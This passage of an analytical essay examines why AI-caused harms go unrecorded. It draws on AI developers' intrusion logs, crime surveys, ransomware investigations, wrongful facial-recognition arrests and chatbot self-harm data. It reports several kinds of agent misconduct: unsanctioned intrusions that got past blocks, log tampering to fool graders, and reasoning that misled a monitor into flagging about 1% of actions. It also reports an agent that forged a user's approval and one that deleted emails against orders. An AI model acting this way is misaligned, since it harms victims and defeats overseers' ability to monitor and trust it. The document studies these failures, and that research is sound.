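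Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Counting milder cases would give a larger number. In October Anthropic described further unwanted activity by its agents on websites it did not name. According to a New York Times story that Willison quotes, the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

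Transcripts can also mislead a language model that reviews them. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the first three intrusions. In the PyPI case, the system flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%. It would have caught the third incident, but probably only because the agent had written that it was doing harm. Developers' counts therefore also depend on what their monitoring detects, and they are more likely to include cases in which the agent writes out what it is doing.

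Agents may also interfere with the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They studied how the agents behaved, so their work offers little on what the victims noticed. But Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents worked for days on ways to trick the program that scored their answers, and that they tried to tamper with logs as part of this. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its own monitors and graders see. But a developer that searches only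 transcripts still relies partly on text that the agent wrote. Records of network traffic, which the agent doesn't write, would be a useful check.

### Cases that came out in other ways

Several other intrusions became public in the same months, and they show how much depends on who happens to look.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access, and in 19 of 122 runs of two exercises they took unsanctioned actions online. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, emailed the project's maintainers under invented names, and used a second account to vouch for the code. According to the institute's paper, as quoted by Willison, the attempts failed and caused no harm that the institute knows of.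 The institute reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

In this case, a person following the project did notice the attack and warned publicly that the code contained malware, which the agent then denied. Noticing it didn't require stored logs or a security team, because anyone could read the proposed code and the attack, like ransomware, could succeed only by persuading a human being. But the person had identified only some bad code and a suspicious account. The institute could show that an AI agent was behind both because it held the transcripts.

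An agent from OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to the AI Incident Database, the incident occurred on 18 June, the agent had bypassed repeated blocks, and OpenAI notified the government. The site's defences had evidently worked some of the time. It is less clear whether anyone in the government had noticed the agent before OpenAI's message, and the database entry might not exist without that message.

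But developers don't always publish what they find. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during tests run by Irregular. Google knew about this by July but disclosed it only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. Its explanation was that the model had done no harm to the companies and had stopped each time it recognised a real target. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw at another company during a test by Irregular, but a news site, the Information, had reported it first (Fortune, 2026). The developers' logs may have been quite complete in these cases, but what the public learned also depended on journalists.

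Outsiders found some cases before the developer had said anything about them. In September four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, some of them disused. Disused wikis are among the most poorly defended victims, because there may be nobody left to notice. Soon afterwards three of the four researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

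The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. It found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases. The edits seem to have begun on 12 May, almost five months before the foundation announced its findings. Throughout that time, the foundation had the traces and people who could interpret them, and it may even have noticed the heavy traffic. But it identified the agents only after other people's discoveries gave it a reason to look. Logs of this kind of harm seem to help a victim mainly after someone has told it what to search for.

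These searches also distort the timing of the record. Intrusions from January, April, May and June became public between July and October, largely because one disclosure prompted the next. The OECD monitor's entry on the Anthropic cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated September, although its summary places them between April and July. A chart of entries dated this way would show a sharp rise in late summer, partly because developers were looking harder.

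### How much two victims can prove

Anthropic's finding that two out of two victims had not noticed is the most informative figure, because Anthropic found the intrusions in its own logs and only then asked the victims. If victims normally noticed three quarters of such intrusions, two in a row would go unnoticed about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25), so a very high detection rate is unlikely. If victims noticed half of them, the same result would occur a quarter of the time, which is not surprising. If all four of Anthropic's victims turned out to have noticed nothing, a detection rate of one half would become about as implausible as three quarters is now.

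Hugging Face could be added as a third case, since OpenAI would probably have found that intrusion from its own side. Of the three victims, only Hugging Face noticed, and it is known to have had excellent monitoring, which fits the claim. However, the intrusions differed greatly in size. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and left a trail of more than 17,000 events. The victims in Anthropic's cases faced a single agent, or four separate runs of the same test, using basic techniques. A large attack that leaves many traces is easier to notice, so the difference in detection may be due as much to the attacks as to the victims.

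A proper comparison would need more cases, but not a huge number. Suppose a developer found 30 comparable intrusions in its logs, half of them at organisations with monitoring and half at organisations without. If the first group noticed 50% of intrusions and the second 3%, about seven or eight victims in the first group would have noticed, and one or none in the second. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. The developer would have to ask every victim whether it had noticed the intrusion and what monitoring it had at the time, then publish the anonymised answers. Anthropic has published whether two victims noticed, but not what monitoring any victim had.

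The agents' victims are closer to a random sample than the victims of ordinary crime, which is useful for such a study. Criminals choose targets for their money or their data, whereas Claude reached one company through a coincidence of names and another through a scanner that happened to install its package. But the agents got in through weak passwords and carelessly exposed pages, so they mostly reached organisations that were easy to enter, and these may also be worse than average at noticing a break-in.

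The agents were looking for a hidden piece of text to complete an exercise, so they had no reason to demand a ransom or sell what they found. Criminals often do one of these, which can eventually alert the victim. The detection rate for these accidental intrusions may therefore be lower than the rate for AI-assisted crime as a whole. It is probably a better guide to espionage, where the intruder also wants only information.

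### Deliberate attackers and private models

Developers find some deliberate attacks themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic reported uncovering an espionage campaign that used Claude against about 30 targets. Its September 2026 threat report covers six months in which its staff identified and disrupted operations by suspected state-backed groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals (Anthropic, 2026).

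These reports cover intrusions that happened outside tests, but they are less suitable for counting. The September report presents only some of the operations that Anthropic found, and a company will naturally pick instructive ones. Such operations are also harder for the developer to detect, because a criminal may pose as a legitimate security tester or give the model only fragments of the work, so that each request looks harmless on its own. In the tests, Anthropic knew that every transcript concerned an attempted break-in, and it still missed one in its first search.

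Each developer can also search only its own logs, so Anthropic could not have found the intrusion at Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not have found the one at the security company. If an attacker switches between two companies' models, each company's logs hold only part of the evidence.

This kind of count entirely misses open-weight models that people run on their own machines, because the developer receives no record of what the models do. Hugging Face relied on this property when it analysed its stolen credentials with GLM-5.2 and kept the data in-house. If the intruder had used such a model this way, no company would have had the transcripts that made it possible to solve the case five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

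## What cybercrime surveys and seized records show about missing reports

Criminologists faced the problem of missing cases long before AI developers did. Police can record only crimes that someone reports or officers discover, and criminologists call the rest the *dark figure* of crime. They usually estimate it by asking a random sample of people what crimes they have experienced, instead of relying on police records.

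### Asking people instead of the police

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which has run since 1981, sends interviewers to households to ask people aged 16 and over about crimes they suffered in the past 12 months, whether or not they told the police. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) scales the answers up to the whole population. The results don't depend on how the police record crime or on how willing victims are to report it.

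Most fraud and computer misuse (mainly hacking and viruses) is never reported to the authorities. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites an ONS estimate that, in the year to September 2024, victims reported one in seven frauds and one in fifteen computer misuse offences to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service. The estimate covers only offences that people had noticed and remembered.

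More recent figures also show a large gap between estimated and reported crime. ONS estimates from its survey that there were 4.5 million frauds and 817,000 computer misuse incidents in the year to June 2026. Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud, received 348,944 direct reports of fraud and 62,241 of computer misuse, about 8% of the survey estimate in each case. This comparison is rough, partly because the survey leaves out businesses.

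Many victims have little to gain from reporting. The ONS estimates that about 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss. Most of these losses were under £250, and victims got all their money back in 2.1 million cases. Someone whose bank has already refunded a card payment has no pressing reason to contact the police.

Reports can also give the wrong trend. Between the year ending March 2024 and the year ending March 2025, the survey estimate of fraud rose by 31% while reports to Action Fraud fell by 4%. For computer misuse, the estimate fell by 32% while reports rose by 36%. Dividing reports by the survey estimates suggests that the reported share of fraud dropped from about 10% to 7%, while the reported share of computer misuse doubled from 4% to 8%. Sampling error and timing may explain some of this, since people interviewed in April 2024 were describing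 crimes from as far back as April 2023. Even so, the reports probably gave the wrong trend for both types of crime.

Even the design of a web form can change the number of reports. Grosz and Raval (2024) studied a redesign of the website where Americans complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. Complaints rose by 28% because more of the people who started a complaint finished it.

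The mix of cases also depends on who reports them. Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, report about three quarters of the fraud that the police record in England and Wales. All of UK Finance's cases and most of Cifas's involve cheques, cards or online bank accounts. This type of fraud makes up only about 8% of reports to Action Fraud. The Office for Statistics Regulation concludes that the police record overrepresents it.

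That seems to fit the claim about well-defended victims, since banks monitor transactions and employ investigators, but the overrepresentation is probably much milder than it looks from the 8%. Action Fraud's reports are a poor basis for comparison because people whose bank has refunded them may not bother to report. In the household survey, bank and credit account fraud accounts for 2.8 million of the 4.5 million frauds, or 62%, though the categories don't match exactly.

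### Why large firms report more attacks

Neither the freight company nor the clinic could appear in a household survey. The nearest equivalent for firms is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Between August and December 2025, researchers surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses, mostly by telephone, about breaches and attacks in the previous 12 months, including failed attacks.

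43% of businesses had identified at least one breach or attack. The figure was 42% for micro firms (fewer than 10 employees), 46% for small firms (10 to 49), 65% for medium firms (50 to 249) and 69% for large ones. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) reported higher figures the year before for medium firms (67%) and large ones (74%).

Large firms may face more attacks because they have more money to steal, more computers to break into and more employees who can receive a fraudulent email. But they are also better placed to notice attacks. Among large firms, 91% had some form of logging or monitoring, compared with 48% of all businesses. The survey respondent worked in IT at about four in ten large firms, compared with 3% of micro firms. DSIT says the lower figures for small firms "may indicate poorer identification and reporting practices", but it does not estimate how much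 of the gap this explains.

The breakdown by type of attack weakly suggests that large firms face more attacks, rather than only noticing more of them. If they only noticed more, the gap between large firms and all businesses should be widest for attacks that are easy to miss and almost disappear for obvious ones. Yet 7% of large firms reported ransomware, which is usually obvious, compared with 1% of all businesses. For outsiders getting into files or networks, which is easier to miss, the figures were 3% and 1%. However, the ransomware figures include failed attempts, which a firm without monitoring might not notice. The numbers are also small, since 3% of the 155 large firms sampled is about five firms.

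Even the large firms seem to underreport phishing. DSIT counts any fraudulent email that reaches staff as a phishing attack, yet 37% of large firms, those with 250 or more employees, reported none in a year. Some respondents probably did not know about the emails or did not think they were worth mentioning.

Similar doubts apply to the trend. The share of businesses that identified a breach or attack fell from 50% to 43% between the 2024 and 2025 editions, mainly because fewer micro and small firms identified phishing. Criminals may have sent these firms fewer fraudulent emails, or the firms may have recognised fewer of them. In interviews for the latest edition, organisations said they thought phishing was increasing. Some also worried that AI was removing the grammatical mistakes that help staff spot it.

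Only 40% of businesses that identified a breach or attack had reported their most disruptive one externally. Among those that had not, 72% said it was not significant enough and 10% did not know who to tell. The 72% may well have been right, because the median cost of the most disruptive breach was £0. Of the 204 businesses that told someone other than an IT provider or parent company, 26% told a bank or card company and 6% told the police.

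### Which fraud victims complain

The FTC sponsored surveys of consumer fraud partly to learn whether the complaints in its database, Consumer Sentinel, represent what consumers experience. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses the surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, victims had complained to someone beyond their family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer. In fewer than 3% of cases, they had complained to a government body. Including the Better Business Bureaus, private organisations that handle complaints about companies, raises the figure to 4.8%.

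Whether victims complained to anyone depended heavily on the type of fraud. Among people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained, compared with under 20% of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. It is easy to recognize that a bill for something you never ordered is wrong, but the customer of a fake repair service may think the computer was broken and now works. Some of the variation may therefore reflect how sure victims were that they had been cheated.

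Fraud victims with more education were more likely to complain. This fits a broader version of the claim, that people with more skills and knowledge are more likely to get their harms recorded. In the Italian survey of firms, by contrast, the largest firms seemed the most inclined to conceal attacks. A fraud victim risks little by complaining to the FTC, but a company that discloses a breach may lose customers.

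*What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?* (Raval, 2016) used victim databases from four law enforcement cases to compare complaints with victims by postal area. In every case, there were several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. Areas with many college graduates produced far more complaints than their number of victims would predict, and heavily black and heavily Hispanic areas produced far fewer.

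Fraud data on black communities show that a group can have an above-average number of entries even when its recording probability is below average. In Consumer Sentinel as a whole, areas where more than 75% of residents are black have a complaint rate about 25% higher than areas where under 5% are, after adjusting for factors such as income and education. But earlier FTC surveys had found that black consumers are also more often victims of fraud, and in Raval's four cases heavily black areas were underrepresented relative to the harm. The data describe areas rather than individuals, and four cases may not be typical.

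A company's records also have an advantage over surveys because they can show who paid for a fraudulent product, including customers who never realised it was fraudulent.

### What the FBI found inside a ransomware gang

FBI agents spent seven months inside the computer systems of Hive, a gang that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. The agents took the keys that unlock the files and gave them to hundreds of victims during the attacks. Officials revealed the operation in January 2023. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), FBI director Christopher Wray estimated that only 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement during those seven months.

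Wray's figure separates failure to report an attack from failure to notice one. Ransomware attackers reveal the attack to demand payment, so nearly all of the missing 80% knew what had happened and did not tell the authorities. The FBI learned of these victims from the gang's systems rather than from their reports, much as AI developers learned of intrusions from their own logs.

The FBI's public ransomware statistics depend on reports from victims, and ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising* notes that companies may pay quietly to avoid bad publicity. Fear of losing customers, the usual explanation for such silence, is unlikely to fully explain it among Hive's victims, because most were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations. The FBI may also have lowered the reporting rate itself, because a victim who had already received a key from an agent had less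 reason to file a report.

If Hive's victims were typical, only about one in five ransomware attacks is reported. That would be a serious undercount, but it would overrepresent well-defended victims only if they were more likely to report than other victims. Wray's estimate covers all of Hive's victims together, so it doesn't show whether the well-defended ones reported more often.

### How a few answers can dominate a survey

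Surveys also have errors, which can be enormous in estimates of total losses. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) explains that researchers estimate a national loss by multiplying the average loss in the sample by the size of the population. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. In a 2006 FTC identity theft survey of about 5,000 people, researchers discarded two doubtful answers that would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total.

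More careful sampling doesn't solve this problem. A small fraction of victims bears most of the losses, so even a perfectly random sample will contain very few of those victims. Reporting errors also don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much someone can exaggerate one.

The title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. The averages should be equal in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women. The discrepancy almost disappears among people who report fewer than 20 partners, so a few men who report very large numbers seem to cause most of it. Cybercrime surveys rarely have a second set of answers that would reveal such an error.

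Surveys also measure rare events poorly. Suppose that 5 people in a sample of 1,000 have suffered a given attack, and that 10 others say they have because they are mistaken or lying. Two thirds of the reported cases would then be false, and a larger sample would not reduce that share. A survey of AI-related intrusions would be vulnerable to this error because few respondents would have a genuine case to report. Victims may also be more or less willing than other people to respond. If half of all victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else does, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is.

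The objection is much weaker for the share of firms that report an attack, because one false answer among 2,112 businesses changes the 43% figure by about 0.05 percentage points. DSIT seems to accept the objection for costs. In the survey's technical report, it says it has stopped publishing average costs because the data are so skewed, and it advises against using the cost figures to estimate a national total.

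However, DSIT still makes a similar calculation for the number of crimes. The median business that suffered any cybercrime had three in the year, but the average was 19, and DSIT used the average to estimate that there were 5.19 million crimes against UK businesses. Some respondents to the previous edition tried to give numbers above the limit of 999, so DSIT raised the limit to 9,999 for several questions. Only 511 businesses in the sample had suffered a cybercrime, so a single answer of 9,999 would add almost 20 to the average, ignoring the survey's weights. That is enough to account for the whole 5.19 million. There is no sign that anyone gave such an answer, but the estimate is weak evidence of the true number because one answer could change it so much.

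According to the same report, the survey could also err in the other direction, because firms that have suffered serious attacks may be less willing to take part. DSIT has no direct evidence of this.

### Harms that victims cannot report in a survey

Even a survey with perfect sampling and honest answers would miss every attack the victim had not noticed. DSIT acknowledges that organisations can describe only the breaches they have detected, so the survey may "systematically underestimate the real level". The survey could have sampled the eleven-employee clinic from the earlier example. If an interviewer had called a month after the intrusion, before the patient complained, the manager would honestly have answered that there had been no breach.

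The formula for recorded cases shows what a survey can recover. The recording probability q can be split into two parts: d, the chance that the victim notices a harm, and r, the chance that a noticed harm goes on to reach the record. Then

recorded cases = n × h × d × r,

survey estimate = n × h × d.

Dividing the number of harms in the record by the number in the survey gives r, the share of noticed harms that reach the record. The detection rate d cancels out, so this comparison can't measure it. The household survey can therefore show that victims report about one in fifteen of the computer misuse offences they know about, but not how many they never notice.

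Splitting q in the earlier worked example shows the effect on comparisons between groups. Suppose that well-defended organisations notice 80% of harms and poorly defended ones notice 10%. These figures are invented but consistent with the values of q used before.

| | Well-defended | Poorly defended |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms | 20 | 600 |
| Harms the victim noticed | 16 | 60 |
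| Recorded cases | 10 | 18 |
| True harm rate | 2% | 6% |
| Harm rate in a perfect survey | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Harm rate in the record | 1.0% | 0.18% |

The survey captures many more harms than the record does, and it reduces the distortion. Well-defended organisations appear 2.7 times as likely to suffer harm as less-defended ones in the survey, compared with 5.6 times in the record. They are actually one third as likely, so the survey still ranks the two groups in the wrong order. The same distortion could explain the higher figures for large firms in DSIT's survey, though those firms could equally be attacked more often.

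Surveys of individuals can sometimes reveal incidents that organisations miss. In 28% of the hacking incidents that people described in the household survey, the offender had obtained their details from an organisation's customer database. A survey of patients might therefore uncover a leak that their clinic had missed, as long as the patients had noticed something or been told about it.

Investigators' case files also include intrusions that the victim did not find. Mandiant reports that 52% of the organisations in its 2025 cases first detected the intrusion themselves, up from 43% in 2024. The rest learned of it from an outsider or from the attacker. The share told by outsiders fell by the same amount, so victims may have become better at detection, or outsiders may have warned fewer of them.

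These figures come from organisations that hired professional investigators, which could bias them in either direction. Such clients probably have more money and better monitoring than most victims, so the share of all victims that find an intrusion themselves could be much lower than 52%. But a firm that spots an intruder early and deals with it alone never becomes a client, so the figures may leave out some of the firms that are best at detecting intrusions.

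## Who can show that an AI system caused the harm

A victim who notices a harm can report it to a survey interviewer or the police, but an entry in an AI incident database also requires some reason to think that an AI system caused the harm. If a patient complains that their records have leaked, the clinic's manager knows about the leak. But to show that an AI agent copied the records, she would need some evidence that the clinic never had, and some that it lost when its computers overwrote it.

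### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information needed to explain why an agent caused harm. The activity log contains all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its instructions, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions. System information covers the exact version of the model, its settings and any recent changes. In serious cases, it also includes access to the model so that investigators can rerun the events. Tool information covers the programs and accounts the agent could use, its permissions and any errors that occurred.

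Suppose an agent sends a customer's files to a stranger. The activity log may contain a web page with hidden malicious instructions. The change log may show that the developer had just altered a filter, and the agent's permissions may show that it had access to files it never needed.

How much of this evidence a victim has depends mainly on whether it was using the agent. The table also includes the deployer, the company that offers the model as part of a product.

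| Evidence | The agent's user | Developer or deployer | Anyone else the agent harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | The user's own requests | All instructions | None |
| Reasoning and actions | What the product displays | The full log, while it lasts | Traces on its own systems |
| Model version, settings and changes | Sometimes the version | Yes | None |
| Tools, accounts and permissions | Often | In part | None |

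A ChatGPT user who reports a problem can include an ID that lets OpenAI's staff find the conversation, but a company has no such ID when someone else's AI agent enters its network.

An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not establish from the public notices whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied. Even a developer with full records may be unsure of a cause. When an update in April 2025 made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined badly.

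Activity logs are useful only if they still exist when the harm is discovered. In August 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for nothing to be stored. The clinic's patient complained two months after the intrusion, so under the 30-day rule the developer would have deleted the log a month before the complaint, unless it had flagged the activity. The freight company noticed the same night and had four weeks to ask for the log. Short retention therefore adds to the advantage of victims who detect harms quickly, provided they can work out which developer to ask.

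But the logs contain private conversations, which is a good reason not to keep them for years. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them longer where harm is more likely or would be more severe, for example when an agent can make purchases.

### Why an agent can pass for a person

A typical line in the freight company's server logs gives a time, a network address, an account name and a request. An agent that logs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary software leaves the same kind of line a person would. Speed and round-the-clock activity are clues, but attackers have long used simple scripts that are just as fast, and an agent can work slowly. The clearest evidence is the agent's written reasoning, which only the developer or the attacker has.

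Even Hugging Face, with its excellent forensics, could not tell which model its intruder ran on. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, notes that outside observers generally cannot identify the model behind a harmful system, so it is often unclear whether someone misused an existing model or built one to do harm. Unless agents carry some identifier, a victim with good logs may be able to show only that the intruder was probably an AI agent.

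It can also be hard to tell whether an agent acted on a person's orders. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that proposed a change to a popular software library on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Readers could not tell from the post whether a person had told the agent to write it. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not explicitly call for such behaviour.

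A transcript can mislead readers about whether an AI system caused the harm. In one documented case, Claude wrote itself a message approving a website launch, acted on it, and then told the user that the user had sent it.

A breach involving AI may be accurately recorded as an ordinary breach. The record might list the cause as a stolen password or a fraudulent email, which is still true if an AI agent used the password or wrote the email. Hoffmann cites a report by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-backed hackers had used ChatGPT for phishing. The recipients of the emails would have had little chance of discovering this themselves.

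AI's role in an accident can go unnoticed in the same way. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business that began when an AI coding tool deleted and recreated an environment. To a customer, this would have looked like any other outage.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

People always notice their own arrest, so a wrongful arrest can be detected without any monitoring, but it is difficult to show that an AI system caused it. Police submit a photo from a crime scene to facial recognition software, which searches a database for people who look similar. If officers then arrest the wrong person, the evidence that software was involved is in police files.

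The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on records of more than 1,000 investigations in which police used facial recognition. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". One Florida department instructed its officers not to document the search. In Miami, searches contributed to at least 186 arrests over four years, and the authorities told only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested that the software had been used. The true share may be somewhat higher because the reporters could not reach everyone. Miami police said they had used some searches for other purposes, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts.

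Information about the software can also get lost as a case passes from one office to another. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, is acting on her behalf. Its article *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, says a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list, where someone ran it through facial recognition. The investigator told police in one county that software had produced the match. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, which made it look as if a person had identified her.

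The number of known cases is small but growing. The Washington Post counted at least seven wrongful arrests in October 2024. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 in June. Part of the increase comes from older cases, since at least three of the additional arrests had already happened when the Post published its count. Williams was added to the list almost five years after her arrest.

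Another case emerged through a lawsuit. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. He is not on the April list. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his suit against the detective to proceed. The detective denies wrongdoing.

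If wrongly arrested people learned about the software as rarely as Miami's arrestees did, the 15 known cases would represent about 240 in total. That multiplier is probably too high, because an innocent person with a good alibi is more likely than most arrestees to have a lawyer who asks how the police found him. But the estimate also leaves out people who learned about the software and never went public.

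The known cases of wrongful arrest involving facial recognition overrepresent people who could prove that the police had the wrong person. Quran Reid spent six days in jail over thefts in Louisiana, and prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole on his face and the thief did not. The detective's sworn statement had attributed the identification to "a credible source", and Reid learned from his lawyer that facial recognition software was involved.

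Francisco Arteaga's case is less clear. He won a ruling in New Jersey that he was entitled to information about the software that had matched him to a robbery, but the New York police, who had run the search, refused to provide it. After four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty to a reduced charge, though he maintains his innocence. The court never tested the match, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* still describes him as misidentified. The same entry covers Reid, whose case also has its own entry. It also covers all 186 Miami arrests, so anyone who counts entries will count those arrests as one incident at most.

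### Refusals of credit, jobs and benefits

Someone who applies for a loan, a job or a benefit will notice a refusal but may not know that a model made the decision. Even if she knows, a single refusal is seldom evidence that anything went wrong. Suppose a lender's new model raises the refusal rate in one district from 20% to 25% for no good reason. Of every 1,000 applicants, the lender now refuses 250, including 50 who would previously have received a loan. None of the 250 can show that she is one of the 50. The harm shows only when someone compares many decisions, and the lender may be the only party that has them all.

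Mengesha and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a harm that databases are unlikely to capture. In it, a lender outside the English-speaking world uses a model that gives people lower credit scores if they live in particular postal areas. No claimant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

Li and colleagues point out that gradually accumulating harms seldom appear in the AIID or AIAAIC, because both define an incident as a single event. Hoffmann suspects that the AIID also underrepresents harm that comes simply from using AI in a particular setting, because such harm is less spectacular than deliberate misuse.

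### Chatbots and self-harm

A chatbot's developer can see far more of what happens than anyone else. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for entries about American users and self-harm, they found 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concern individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six concern individuals, three describe safety tests in which chatbots responded badly, and three are general stories, one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

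In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, so that share would be almost 1.3 million people a week.

OpenAI counts people by what they write, regardless of how the chatbot replies, while the AIID counts events in which someone alleges that a chatbot did harm. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the AIID misses more than a million harms a week. Many of the people OpenAI counts would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, and some may have got help from it. OpenAI's figure also covers users of one product around the world in a single week, while the 12 entries cover a year of public reports about several chatbots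 in one country.

OpenAI's estimate is also uncertain. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would account for two thirds of the 0.15%.

To estimate harm from signs of distress, an analyst must know how often the chatbot responded badly. Based on OpenAI's test results, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. From these rates, they estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But OpenAI selected the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A response can also fail the test by falling short of OpenAI's guidelines in a minor way. The estimates are therefore probably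 too high, perhaps by a large factor.

The improvement during late 2025 is more credible. The failure rate in OpenAI's automated test fell 61%, from 23% to 9%, between the August and October versions of the model, and the company estimates a 65% drop in actual use.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check these figures without access to the conversations. A family that finds a transcript after a death has strong evidence for one case but can't tell how common such cases are.

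### Press, courts and people who post transcripts

Press interest can bring a case to light, but it can also lead to several entries for the same case. In the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

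The media's preference for striking stories may skew coverage towards certain companies more than towards certain victims, since a bad answer from ChatGPT makes a better story than the same answer from an obscure firm's chatbot, whoever received it. Language also affects which incidents get recorded, and has little to do with how well a victim monitors its computers, as the late arrival of the Kosovan cases showed.

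Victims who sue tend to have a clear loss and a lawyer willing to take the case. Being sympathetic probably helps too. Porcha Woodruff, who is on the ACLU's list, was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. But a lawsuit can make up for a lack of logs, because a court can order the other side to hand over its records. This may be the only way for people with no evidence of their own to get any, although, as Arteaga found, a favourable ruling is not always enough.

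Some users bypass journalists and courts by posting transcripts online. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. The posts mentioned AI together with some sign of trouble, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The researchers used language models to narrow these to 895 credible reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes or concealing what they were doing. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. The AIID had captured only a small fraction of these incidents.

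Most of the 698 cases were minor. On a scale from 0 to 9, 516 received a 5, the lowest score that counted. Some screenshots may be fake, and some of the behaviour may have been simple error. A model assigned the scores, which matched human reviewers' scores slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other, but the comparison used only 52 posts.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. More discussion of the subject therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. But people were also using more agents, and there is no count of the interactions in which nothing went wrong.

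People who post transcripts, like well-defended organisations, can see much of what the agent does and know enough to recognise odd behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their data to favour technically literate users and to miss professionals whose employers do not let them share transcripts. A skilled hobbyist is therefore more likely to appear in the data than a novice, who may not notice a problem, or a company, which may notice one but not disclose it.

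### Where "well-defended" is the right description

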